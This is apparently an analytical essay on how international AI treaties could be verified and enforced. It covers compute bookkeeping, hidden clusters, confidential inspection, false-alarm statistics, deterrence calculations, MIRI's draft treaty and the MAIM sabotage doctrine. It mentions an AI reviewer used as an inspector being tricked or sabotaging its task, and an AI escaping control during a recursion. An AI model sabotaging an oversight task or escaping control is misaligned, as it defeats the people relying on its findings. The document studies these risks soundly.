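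Baker and colleagues think measurements from outside the chip suit situations where a small fraction of computing can safely go undeclared. That fraction becomes more dangerous as the number of chips grows and algorithms improve, so a margin of error that is acceptable one year could be too wide a few years later.

### Clusters that nobody declared

Bookkeeping works only for clusters that inspectors know about. Satellites can identify a data centre by its cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they can do so reliably for sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site a tenth that size uses the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed four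 smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

They are less confident about operators who try to hide, and don't think inspectors could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although concealing one at the top of the range would be difficult. By rough calculation, 10,000 H100s running at half their theoretical speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over three weeks but would need about six years to reach 10²⁷. With 100,000 of them, 10²⁷ would take less than eight months. A treaty with a high compute limit could therefore still work despite one hidden cluster at the bottom of the range, but a treaty with a low limit could not.

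Inspectors can use chip records to narrow their search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to follow because few firms can make them or the machines and memory they depend on. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for old ones only once, when the treaty began. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many scattered sites.

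Whether anyone could compel the owners to report is less clear. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. She rated the data-centre equivalent of the agency's itemised uranium inventory as having low feasibility for now, because it needs a central body that can demand the inventory. She rated a public database of news, patents, shipping data and research papers as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without asking any government. The database would have gaps, but it could be used as the IAEA uses public information, to cross-check what states report and what inspectors measure.

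### Showing enough without showing too much

The United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests in 1963. One disagreement was over how many inspections to allow each year to tell underground tests from earthquakes. Moscow offered three and Washington wanted seven, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests out. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying may also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later war. This problem is worst when inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

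One cluster in an AI data centre may serve chatbot customers, a laboratory's unreleased research and a military programme in the same week. An inspector checking the size of one training run could learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Theft is also a greater danger than it was with missiles, because a rival could obtain a model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, but could not obtain a warhead by photographing it.

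Arms controllers have found partial ways to verify compliance without exposing secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspections under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia. The hosts opened the front ends of missiles but put a soft cover over the contents, so inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. The equivalent for AI would let inspectors learn whether a state had complied and very little else.

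One version uses a computing facility with two layers of security. The inspectors supply and operate the machines inside, while the inspected state guards the outside and controls what leaves. The state brings in its models, data and code, and the inspectors run their tests on them. In the strictest form, the only output is a "yes" or "no". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a related approach with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets a test run on data without revealing the data to the tester.

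The hard part is choosing who runs the tests, because fixed software can't investigate unexpected results and human inspectors remember what they see. Baker and colleagues suggest using an AI system, which could devise new tests as it went and have its memory wiped afterward by its operators. In 2025 they were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough. In 2026, Scher notes that programmers increasingly use AI tools to review code, and he proposes adapting them to screen a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents and to output only findings about compliance. The difficulties he raises are mostly about whether inspectors could be sure that every required review happened, that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer, and that the reviewer wasn't sabotaging the job.

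A reviewer also depends on the information it receives. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which deals with domestic rules such as the EU's AI Act, warns that an automated inspector will pass an illegal system if nobody gives it the incriminating facts. The review therefore depends on whether declarations are complete, which is where a party has the most opportunity to cheat.

### What governments don't learn from a verdict

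A bare verdict protects the inspected state but leaves out information that governments need to decide on a response. They would not learn how serious a breach was, such as whether someone filed a register late or trained a forbidden model. Nor would they learn which of the four claims had failed, how confident the inspectors were, or whether the breach was still going on. For example, the IAEA's 2025 finding against Iran rested largely on long-past activities, but a government that received only the word "non-compliant" could easily have taken it to mean that inspectors had found a bomb programme. Inspectors had also measured Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which was more urgent but was not itself the basis of the finding.

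A verdict is also hard to contest, because an accused state can't rebut evidence that nobody is allowed to see. Its allies have no reason to trust the machine's verdict, and a suspicious rival could dismiss a certification of compliance just as easily.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties can adjust how much the inspectors disclose. The inspectors could release only a "yes" or "no", name the declaration that needs a closer look, or release much more. A few kilobytes might be enough to expose a valuable algorithm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have its technical body pass everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each could reach its own conclusion. That would settle doubts about the inspectors' verdict but bring back the fear of spying that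 releasing only a verdict was meant to remove. A workable compromise might be to release the type, scale and dates of a breach and keep the underlying code secret, though a rival would still learn something from those details.

Daley (2026), in an article for War on the Rocks, doubts that better technology will resolve this conflict, because easing one problem of verification can worsen another. More access gives more assurance but also reveals more secrets. Limiting access protects the secrets but leaves uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand still more access. Better analysis doesn't solve this, because an AI that can spot a forbidden training run can also draw other conclusions from harmless-looking compliance data. A long series of "yes" verdicts might reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, especially to someone who can compare the dates with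 satellite pictures and hiring records. Governments also have to worry about what a rival could extract from stored data with the tools available in ten years.

Daley's remedy is to let the inspected state confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He regards it as conjecture whether this can be done for AI against a hostile state. Cankaya and colleagues' proposed device is a step in that direction, since the operator could watch the hashes go out and no readable data would leave. But inspectors might still learn something from the number and timing of the hashes. Daley presents his loop as a possibility and doesn't measure its strength. It seems strongest for monitoring that yields continuous records and weaker for an occasional yes-or-no check. His example is a modest treaty in which two rivals only warn each other of large training runs, and it assumes that both want the warning.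 A rival that believes a small lead could become permanent has good reason to refuse any monitoring.

### False alarms and inconclusive findings

False alarms limit what inspectors can conclude when a test flags a site. Suppose that one site in 100 is breaking the rules, and that a test flags 90 per cent of violators and 2 per cent of compliant sites. Of 1,000 sites, a number within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cite for data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, ten would be violators. The test would flag nine of them and about 20 of the 990 compliant sites, so a flagged site would have about a 31 per cent chance of being a violator.

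The inspectors then give the flagged sites a second, independent test with the same error rates. It flags about eight of the nine violators and, on average, fewer than one of the 20 innocent sites, so a site flagged twice has about a 95 per cent chance of being a violator.

| Share of sites violating | Chance of violation after one flag | After two independent flags | After one flag and one clean result |
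|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 67% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 95% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% | Over 99% | 34% |

The last column shows why some findings would be inconclusive. A site with one flag and one clean result is four times as likely to be violating as a site picked at random, but it is still almost certainly innocent. Inspectors couldn't honestly call it compliant or non-compliant, and if they had to choose one, they would mislead someone. There is a precedent for a third answer, that the evidence is inconclusive, in the part of the 2025 finding on Iran about whether nuclear material had gone to weapons.

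The table shows how governments can disagree in good faith. A government that thinks its rival cheats at one site in ten will read a single flag as an 83 per cent chance that the site is cheating, while one that thinks the rival cheats at one site in a thousand will read it as a 4 per cent chance. More evidence narrows the gap, and two independent flags close most of it.

Much therefore depends on whether the second test is independent. A site may have triggered the first alarm for a lasting but lawful reason, such as code that draws power in an odd pattern. If half the false alarms have such a cause and it also sets off the second test, about ten innocent sites will be flagged twice. The chance that a site with two flags is violating then falls from 95 per cent to about 45 per cent.

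The six layers are connected in similar ways. The sensors and the re-running of declared work may rely on the same trusted machines, so a spy who compromised those machines could undermine both. A whistleblower's report and an intelligence report may come from the same disgruntled employee. A state clever enough to fool the power meters has probably thought about the network taps too, so two clean results are weaker evidence than they would be if the layers were independent. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", and a treaty's designers would have to test that claim by having experts attack several layers at once.

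When a result is unclear, Baker and colleagues recommend asking the operator to explain it and, if necessary, opening a focused investigation. Inspectors would take larger random samples at the suspect site, interview more of its staff or run new tests. The IAEA similarly has a plant measure its whole inventory again when the agency's figures don't add up, which is slow and expensive. Operators have a reason to keep good records if bad ones lead to that kind of visit. In a follow-up, it is best to collect a different kind of evidence, since repeating a test mostly repeats its mistakes.

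If doubts remain, the inspectors could ask for more intrusive access, such as a direct look at the code, or ask the operator to switch off the cluster while they investigate. A pause would show that no violation was continuing there, but it would be very expensive for an innocent company. An inspectorate without power to punish could only request a pause, which the operator or its government would have to carry out. The inspectors would report a refusal to other states as further evidence.

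## How states would act on a finding about AI

In January 1961, diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and arguing over how to detect hidden ones. That month *Foreign Affairs* published *After Detection – What?* by Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation analyst who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Iklé thought the negotiators were neglecting what would happen after a violation was detected. A government tempted to cheat weighs what it would gain against how other governments would respond if they found out. A high risk of detection won't deter it if it expects a weak response. Before signing, then, a government should ask whether it could respond to a violation, politically and militarily, as well as whether anyone could detect one.

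European states had already failed to act on a known treaty violation. In the early 1930s British ministers knew that Germany was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons in 1936 that if he had campaigned for rearmament a few years earlier, he would certainly have lost the election.

Proposals for AI agreements offer several answers to Iklé's question of what happens after a violation is detected, including trade bans, a general return to racing, and air strikes. States would decide for themselves whether to take any of these steps, so the proposals need to give a reason to expect that they would.

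### Punishment that nobody orders

In the 12th and 13th centuries, merchants from across Europe met at the fairs of Champagne. They often dealt with strangers, and no government could pursue a cheat across so many borders. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modelled how private judges could keep such merchants honest by applying commercial custom, the law merchant. The judge in their model keeps a record of who has refused to pay damages, but cannot seize goods or arrest anyone.

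The traders in the model meet in pairs, with a new partner each time. Before a deal, a trader can pay the judge a small fee to learn whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. Each then trades honestly or cheats. A trader who paid the fee and was cheated can complain, and the judge awards damages. The cheater may refuse to pay, but the judge records the refusal, and later partners who consult the record will not trust him.

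In a simplified version, an honest deal is worth 1 to each side, the fee is Q, and δ is the weight a trader gives to the next deal compared with the present one. A cheat will pay damages of J if they cost him less than the trade he would lose by refusing:

*J < δ(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − δ)*

If a trader earns 1 by being honest and 3 by cheating, damages of slightly more than 2 remove the profit from cheating. With a fee of 0.1 and a discount factor δ of 0.9, future trade is worth 8.1 to him, so a trader who cheats will pay the damages to stay in the market. With a δ of 0.6, future trade is worth only 1.35, so he keeps the money and leaves.

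An inspectorate could publish its findings on whether states were complying with an AI agreement. States would then refuse to sell chips to a violator because they no longer trusted it, without a central body having to order the punishment.

The analogy is weakest on the cost of punishment. Traders in the model lose nothing by shunning a known cheat, who would only cheat them again. A state that stops selling chips to a violator loses the sales, and one that imposes sanctions on a large economy hurts its own companies, so each state would rather leave the punishment to the others. Punishment in the model also works only if the cheat needs the market. A country with its own chip factories and a billion customers can do without foreign trade much more easily than a cloth merchant could do without the fair.

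*Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002), by the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, argues that the way a treaty gathers information depends partly on whether the victims of a breach can easily detect it themselves. An exporter soon notices when a foreign government closes its market illegally, so trade agreements can rely on complaints. A secret AI training run has no such victim, or none until much later. This favours a central inspectorate for AI, and it means that most governments might first learn of a breach from the inspectorate's finding.

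*Why Comply?* (Dai 2005) argues that a finding can also influence citizens of the accused state. Those who want their government to keep a treaty often can't tell whether it is doing so. An international body can tell them, and they can then vote against a government that breaks the treaty. An American administration would have to explain a finding about AI to Congress, the press and the courts, while the Chinese leadership could keep one out of the domestic news. An AI treaty that relied on domestic pressure would therefore bind the United States much more tightly than China, the other leading AI power.

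### When a violation pays

Iklé's point reduces to a simple condition. A state is better off complying when

*gain from violating < chance of a finding × chance that states act on it × loss they can impose*

Suppose that a violation is worth 10 to the violator, inspectors have a 0.8 chance of establishing it, and other states can impose a loss of 30. If those states always acted on a finding, the violator's expected loss would be 24. The expected loss would still exceed the gain if the violator expected them to act more than about 42 per cent of the time. States could therefore be fairly unreliable and still deter the violation.

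Now suppose the violator is a great power, and the worst that others are willing or able to do would cause it a loss of 12. Even if they acted every time, its expected loss would be 9.6, which is less than its gain.

| Loss states can impose | Chance of a finding | How often states must act to deter a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8 | More than 42% |
| 30 | 1 | More than 33% |
| 15 | 0.8 | More than 83% |
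| 12 | 0.8 | No rate is enough |
| 12 | 1 | More than 83% |

With perfect inspection, the great power could be deterred, but only if other states almost never hesitated to confront it. It is one of the strongest countries in the world, so 83 per cent looks optimistic.

The loss also comes from several states, and some can impose more of it than others. Suppose one strong state accounts for 20 of the 30 and all the others together for 10. If the strong state stays out, the expected loss is at most 8 and the violation is still worthwhile, whatever the others do. An ally of the strong state can then cheat safely, while a small country without a powerful friend can't, even though the inspectors would apply the same rules to both.

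False findings also weaken deterrence, because a state has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway. If a state faces a 0.1 chance of a false finding even when it complies, compliance reduces its chance of a finding by only 0.7, not 0.8. States must then act on more than 48 per cent of findings to deter the same violation.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, and the gain from cheating is the most contested. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance may value that dominance so highly that no loss could outweigh it. A government that expects superintelligence to escape control and kill everyone sees nothing to gain by cheating and hardly needs deterring. So the case for strong enforcement rests mostly on governments that believe superintelligence would be powerful but doubt that it would be dangerous.

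A response can also take away part of the gain. Suppose a quick reaction stops the great power's project halfway, so that it gains only 5 and still loses 12, leaving it 7 worse off. The violation is then no longer worthwhile if states respond more than 74 per cent of the time, whereas in the earlier case no response rate was high enough. Speed matters much more here than it did in Iran, where the Board took 15 months to refer its second finding. Sanctions take years to hurt, so they do little to stop a project that may last months.

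### Certified jurisdictions and trade bans

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states enforce AI standards through trade. An international AI organisation would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions based on whether their governments regulate AI developers properly. Each government would remain responsible for its own developers. Participating states would ban imports of goods that use AI from uncertified jurisdictions and refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to them.

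The idea comes from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how well states oversee their airlines, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessment, and airlines from a country that fails can't add new routes to the United States. Governments that want their airlines to fly there have a strong reason to improve their oversight.

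Certification also changes who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under an arrangement like the IAEA's, a state faces no consequences until inspectors find it in non-compliance, so it gains from confusing them. Under certification, a state can lose market access after an inconclusive result. Suppose that inspectors examining a violator have a 0.5 chance of proving the violation, a 0.3 chance of reaching no conclusion and a 0.2 chance of being fooled. Suppose also that the violator gains 10 from the violation and loses 30 if other states respond. If those states respond only to proof, they must act on it more than 67 per cent of the time to deter the violation. If they also respond to inconclusive results, acting 42 per cent of the time is enough.

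Honest states can also lose certification, either for having poor records or for guarding military secrets. Poor countries with small regulatory agencies would probably be most at risk. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep its certificate while its army trained a more dangerous system.

An import ban would be hard to apply, because companies use AI to write software, design parts and answer customers, and little in the finished product shows which model they used. A ban on chip exports is simpler because few companies make the chips, but it can come too late. A violator that already owns 10,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in a little over three weeks without buying another chip. Export bans therefore work better against states that still have to build their clusters, which could be most states but not the two that lead in AI.

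Some of the states that would have to cooperate in such a ban already cooperate for other reasons. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The partners are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promised to work together against economic coercion and against the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could endanger national security.

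This group could one day carry out a trade response, but it has no inspectorate, and its members can act without a finding. VOA's list of members also omits Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands, home to the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

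China has a further reason to discount the threat of a chip ban. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to it since 2022, without any treaty or international finding, so the threat adds little to what China would lose by breaking an agreement. The restrictions would be more useful if the United States offered to lift them once China was certified as compliant, as states lifted sanctions on Iran in 2016 after the IAEA verified that it had taken the agreed steps. China would then have access to chips to lose, but American governments would have to give up a restriction that they value for its own sake.

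### Agreements that hold while everyone complies

Two rivals that can't credibly impose sanctions on each other can still respond to a violation by no longer complying themselves. The 2025 report *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a type of agreement that relies on this response. Manufacturers would fit AI chips with secure processors that can check what the chips are doing. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would enforce the agreed rules automatically and refuse forbidden work. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips would only produce evidence that their owner was keeping the rules. The owner could still break them, and the other parties could then abandon their own restraint.

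Unlike the threat of sanctions, the threat to resume forbidden AI work is easy to believe. A government that learns of a rival's forbidden project will want to resume its own, whatever it promised, and can do so without anyone's vote. The threat also works against a great power, because the violator loses its rival's restraint.

The threat to resume racing deters a state from cheating only if that state values its rival's restraint for long enough. Suppose that each of two rivals gets a benefit of 6 a year while both comply and 2 a year while both race. A state that cheats alone gets 10 in the first year, after which its rival finds out and both race. Compared with complying, the cheat gains 4 in the first year and loses 4 in every later one. Cheating therefore benefits a state only if it expects the contest to matter for less than one more year after the first. That would be an odd belief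 in an ordinary arms race, but some governments might hold it about AI if they think a lead of a few months could settle the contest.

If states respond to a violation by resuming their own AI development, the resulting race exposes every other country to the risk that the agreement was meant to prevent. The threat of resumption also wouldn't deter a small country that built a dangerous model if it had no stake in the restraint of the United States and China, and neither of them would want to resume work for that reason. Against small countries, the agreement would need trade bans or force.

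### MIRI's draft treaty and its last resort

The most detailed text on what happens after a finding comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The text has two versions, which propose different institutions.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an Executive Council that would begin with the United States and China and might later admit others. The agreement would help each of the two verify compliance independently. States would start enforcement with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt a project by other means. MIRI's researchers think an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause without global enforcement would probably gain a couple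 of years before the next country did. The two powers would therefore need a response that could stop third countries within that time.

China and the United States would have more trouble acting on findings against each other than against other states. Neither can outvote the other on a two-member council, so a finding against one of them would have no effect there unless the accused state agreed with it. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that leaders may one day weigh the danger of a rival's covert project against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Cancelling the agreement is also the last response available under a verification-based chip agreement.

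The second version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for such a halt. It replaces the council of two with an International Superintelligence Agency. The agency's Executive Council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. Each member would have one vote and most decisions would need a simple majority, so the great powers would have permanent seats without a veto, as Baruch wanted in 1946.

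Article XI sets out how a dispute becomes a finding. A state with a concern about another notifies that state, the agency's head and the Council. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to adjudicate. It can also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site and needs approval from a majority of the Council. The host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours, and both states must have approved the members of the team. The Council has no deadline for its decision, and no rule stops the accused state from voting on its own case.

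If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the drafters call Protective Actions. The agency would have more authority than the IAEA, since it could also order operators to pause a training run whose results worried it. But it could not force a state to comply. A majority could order China to surrender its chips, for instance, but if China refused, enforcement would depend on other states.

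MIRI's draft treaty also lets an accused state correct a violation. Under Article IV, a government that discovers an oversized training run on its territory must report it to the agency and halt it. If a company broke the rules, its government can then cooperate and treat the company as the offender, which is the easiest response for everyone. When the agency decides that a declared run violates the treaty, it must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. Governments would see some of the evidence in serious cases, while the agency would keep the details of lawful runs confidential.

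Under Article XII, Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A state may take them when there is "credible evidence" that another state or group is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The target need not be a party to the treaty. The Council can recommend an action after a finding, but a state can act without a finding, an inspection or the Council's permission, and it decides for itself whether the evidence is credible.

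The category of "activities aimed at developing or deploying" superintelligence is broad because, under Article II, unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating it. Other states would therefore not have to prove intent. The limit for new models is 10²⁴ operations, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. A state that secretly trained such a model would count as pursuing superintelligence, and other states could use force against it if they considered that necessary and proportionate.

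Under the draft agreement, Protective Actions are a last resort. States should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans, an appeal to the Security Council or similar measures, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". But Article XII opens with the argument that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action, so a government eager to strike could claim the exception in almost any case.

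The drafters have a reason for this, since a violator could finish a training run before the Article XI process ended. At half their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days, and the accused state has five days just to clarify. But a run at the limit is smaller than those behind several models already on the market, because the treaty sets the limit low to leave a wide margin. A run a thousand times larger would take the same cluster about six years. In most cases large enough to justify bombing a data centre, there would be time for an inspection, unless the violator had a far bigger cluster or a much more efficient method.

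The inspectorate has a clearer role in ending an attack than in starting one, since a state can use force without a prior finding. The acting state must publish a statement of the attack's purpose and when it will stop. It has to stop when the inspectorate certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware, or when the acting state concludes that the threat has passed. The Council then reviews the action and can treat an unnecessary or disproportionate one as a violation under Article XI. To certify that the activity has ceased, inspectors would need access to a country under attack, and the IAEA lost such access in Iran as soon as the bombing began.

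Parties also promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions that meet the treaty's conditions, but states outside the treaty have made no such promise. Even among parties, the promise is weakest right after an attack, because the Council won't yet have reviewed it. A government whose data centre was attacked would have to decide at once whether the attack was lawful, and it would probably decide that it wasn't.

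The legal basis is also disputable. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and many lawyers reject even the narrower claim that a state may strike first against an imminent attack. The Charter also prevails over treaties that conflict with it. States that accept Article XII have arguably consented to such actions on their own territory, but they cannot consent for a country that never joined.

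A state that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, under the agency's supervision, hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. It remains open to Protective Actions afterward. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and lets a departing state keep its nuclear plants. The AI treaty's terms would close that gap if a state obeyed them, but a government that meant to build superintelligence would have little reason to surrender its chips.

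### What American and Chinese experts have proposed

No government has endorsed anything like Article XII, and joint proposals by American and Chinese experts are much more modest. In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed measures on military AI. Both had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The main source for their proposals is Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which pairs American and Chinese perspectives on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

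The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report, describes proposals by two experts, Sisson and Jiang. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Reuters mentions no inspectorate in these proposals and no penalty for states that break the rules.

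An inspectorate would struggle to verify compliance with such rules anyway. Investigators might trace an attack on a command network to Chinese or American computers, but the evidence of whether a person ordered it would be in the attacker's own records. Inspectors also couldn't make any finding without Jiang's shared definition, because the two governments could use the same words for very different degrees of automation, leaving inspectors no standard to apply.

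The lack of penalties matters less here than it would in a limit on training, because a country whose nuclear command system is attacked is likely to notice and can respond on its own. Sisson and Jiang worry that it would respond too fast, within minutes, to an accident. The other government could use a hotline to explain, but it would be the suspect and would have nothing to back up its account. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that Chinese officials would answer, since they refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She expects them to wait for their leaders to agree on a response, which could take days.

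Official talks are at an even earlier stage. In September 2026, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, discussed a channel for their governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. VOA reported that the channel was not yet working by mid-November and that communication relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said that month that the two sides would also discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems. Shared tests could eventually give inspectors a common standard, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to act on the results.

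*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western scholars, examines how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into claims that can be checked. It discusses three ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and calls for research on methods that both sides would trust. The abstract covers what verification could and couldn't do, but not how a state should respond when a claim turns out to be false. This omission may have made the paper easier to write together, since discussing responses would mean naming what each country could do to the other.

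The Chinese and U.S. governments would also handle a finding differently. In China, the Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control is responsible for AI, as well as for nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI, and they would first have to agree on which of them should recommend a response.

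## How mutual sabotage is meant to lead to inspection

Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet had a strong enough reason to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of sabotage could provide one. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage would also give rivals the bargaining power to demand inspections, even if they have signed nothing and barely trust each other. If this is right, states could establish verification without negotiating a treaty first.

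### The path from threats to joint control

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research and design their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working at once, each doing world-class research at about 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. The state running the recursion might lose control of the result, which would put every country in danger, or it might keep control and build weapons that no rival could match. A rival government would lose in either case, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to act before the project is finished.

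Hendrycks and colleagues also think rivals could disable a state's bid for AI dominance. Large data centres are easy to see, and no country can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also use covert or digital means, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks probably unnecessary. Any state that seeks dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project. On this view, MAIM already exists, and governments only have to recognise it.

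Inspection would help because spies make mistakes. A government relying on them alone might sabotage a data centre that only ran a chatbot for the public. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of attack "gives states the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals", and inspectors could then tell a dangerous project from an ordinary service. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's unarmed aircraft fly overhead to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments.

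Later, states might add joint off-switches that let them stop a project together. After a period of economic growth and easing tension, they could together run a slow recursion, a process each had threatened to stop the other from running alone. They would do so under joint supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits.

| Step | How far Hendrycks and colleagues support it | What remains open |
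|---|---|---|
| Rivals spy on each other and threaten sabotage | Argued at length, from states' motives and the weakness of data centres | How a government would make the threat believable |
| The threat gives them leverage to demand inspection | Asserted in one sentence | Why a rival would open its sites and not hide them |
| Inspection prevents mistaken attacks | Argued briefly, with Open Skies as the precedent | Who inspects, and what counts as a breach |
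| States agree on joint off-switches | Named, but not described | Who could use them |
| States develop superintelligence slowly and together | Sketched in a few sentences as a possibility | How the supervisors would keep control |

The second step matters most for an inspectorate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, add that states won't hurry to set up verification without a strong cause, and that deterrence is a realistic one. This is a good reason to think states need pressure, but it doesn't show that a state under pressure would let inspectors in.

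### Who inspects, and what they look for

In their chapter on deterrence and their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues don't say who would inspect. They mention "mutual observation", which suggests that each rival would inspect the other, perhaps with AI systems doing the most sensitive work. The people gathering the evidence would then work for the government that decides whether to attack. An international inspectorate would separate those two jobs, but the MAIM argument doesn't require one.

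They are a little clearer about what counts as a breach. They distinguish "destabilizing" projects from acceptable use, and Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion a red line, defining it as fully autonomous AI research rather than research in which AI assists. A company will probably move gradually from assisted to autonomous research, and a laboratory where people approve only the biggest decisions could count as either. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most leading AI developers intend to attempt a recursion, so a government that accepted this limit would have to start by restraining its own industry.

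Inspectors would struggle to spot a recursion from the outside, because running 10,000 copies of a model as researchers is the same kind of computing as running 10,000 copies to answer customers. They could tell that a cluster was busy by counting chips and reading power meters, but they would have to see what the models were working on to know whether the work was dangerous, and states are least willing to give that sort of access.

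Hendrycks and colleagues also don't promise that a project which passes inspection will be safe from attack, only that transparency and verification reduce the risk. In MIRI's draft treaty, a state using force must stop once the inspectorate certifies that the forbidden activity has ended. MAIM has no such rule, so a state would break no commitment by attacking a data centre the day after it passed inspection.

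The off-switches raise a similar problem. In a separate discussion of smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that need regular cryptographic authorisation to keep running. Suppose rivals adapted this so that both governments had to renew the authorisation. Either one could then shut down the other's chips by refusing, much as a single government could restore the UN sanctions on Iran under snapback, and this would give each government power over the other's economy. If a shutdown instead required both governments to agree, the accused state could block it, so the off-switch would be useless against a state determined to cheat.

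### What rivals can see of each other

Threats of sabotage work only if governments can tell when a rival is bidding for dominance. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can, and gives his reasons in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but new algorithms and better use of data may matter as much. DeepSeek built its R1 model for far less than leading American models cost, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A breakthrough could also come faster than an intelligence agency can confirm it. The work is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States alone. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to hide its progress or put out false information that makes it look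 further behind.

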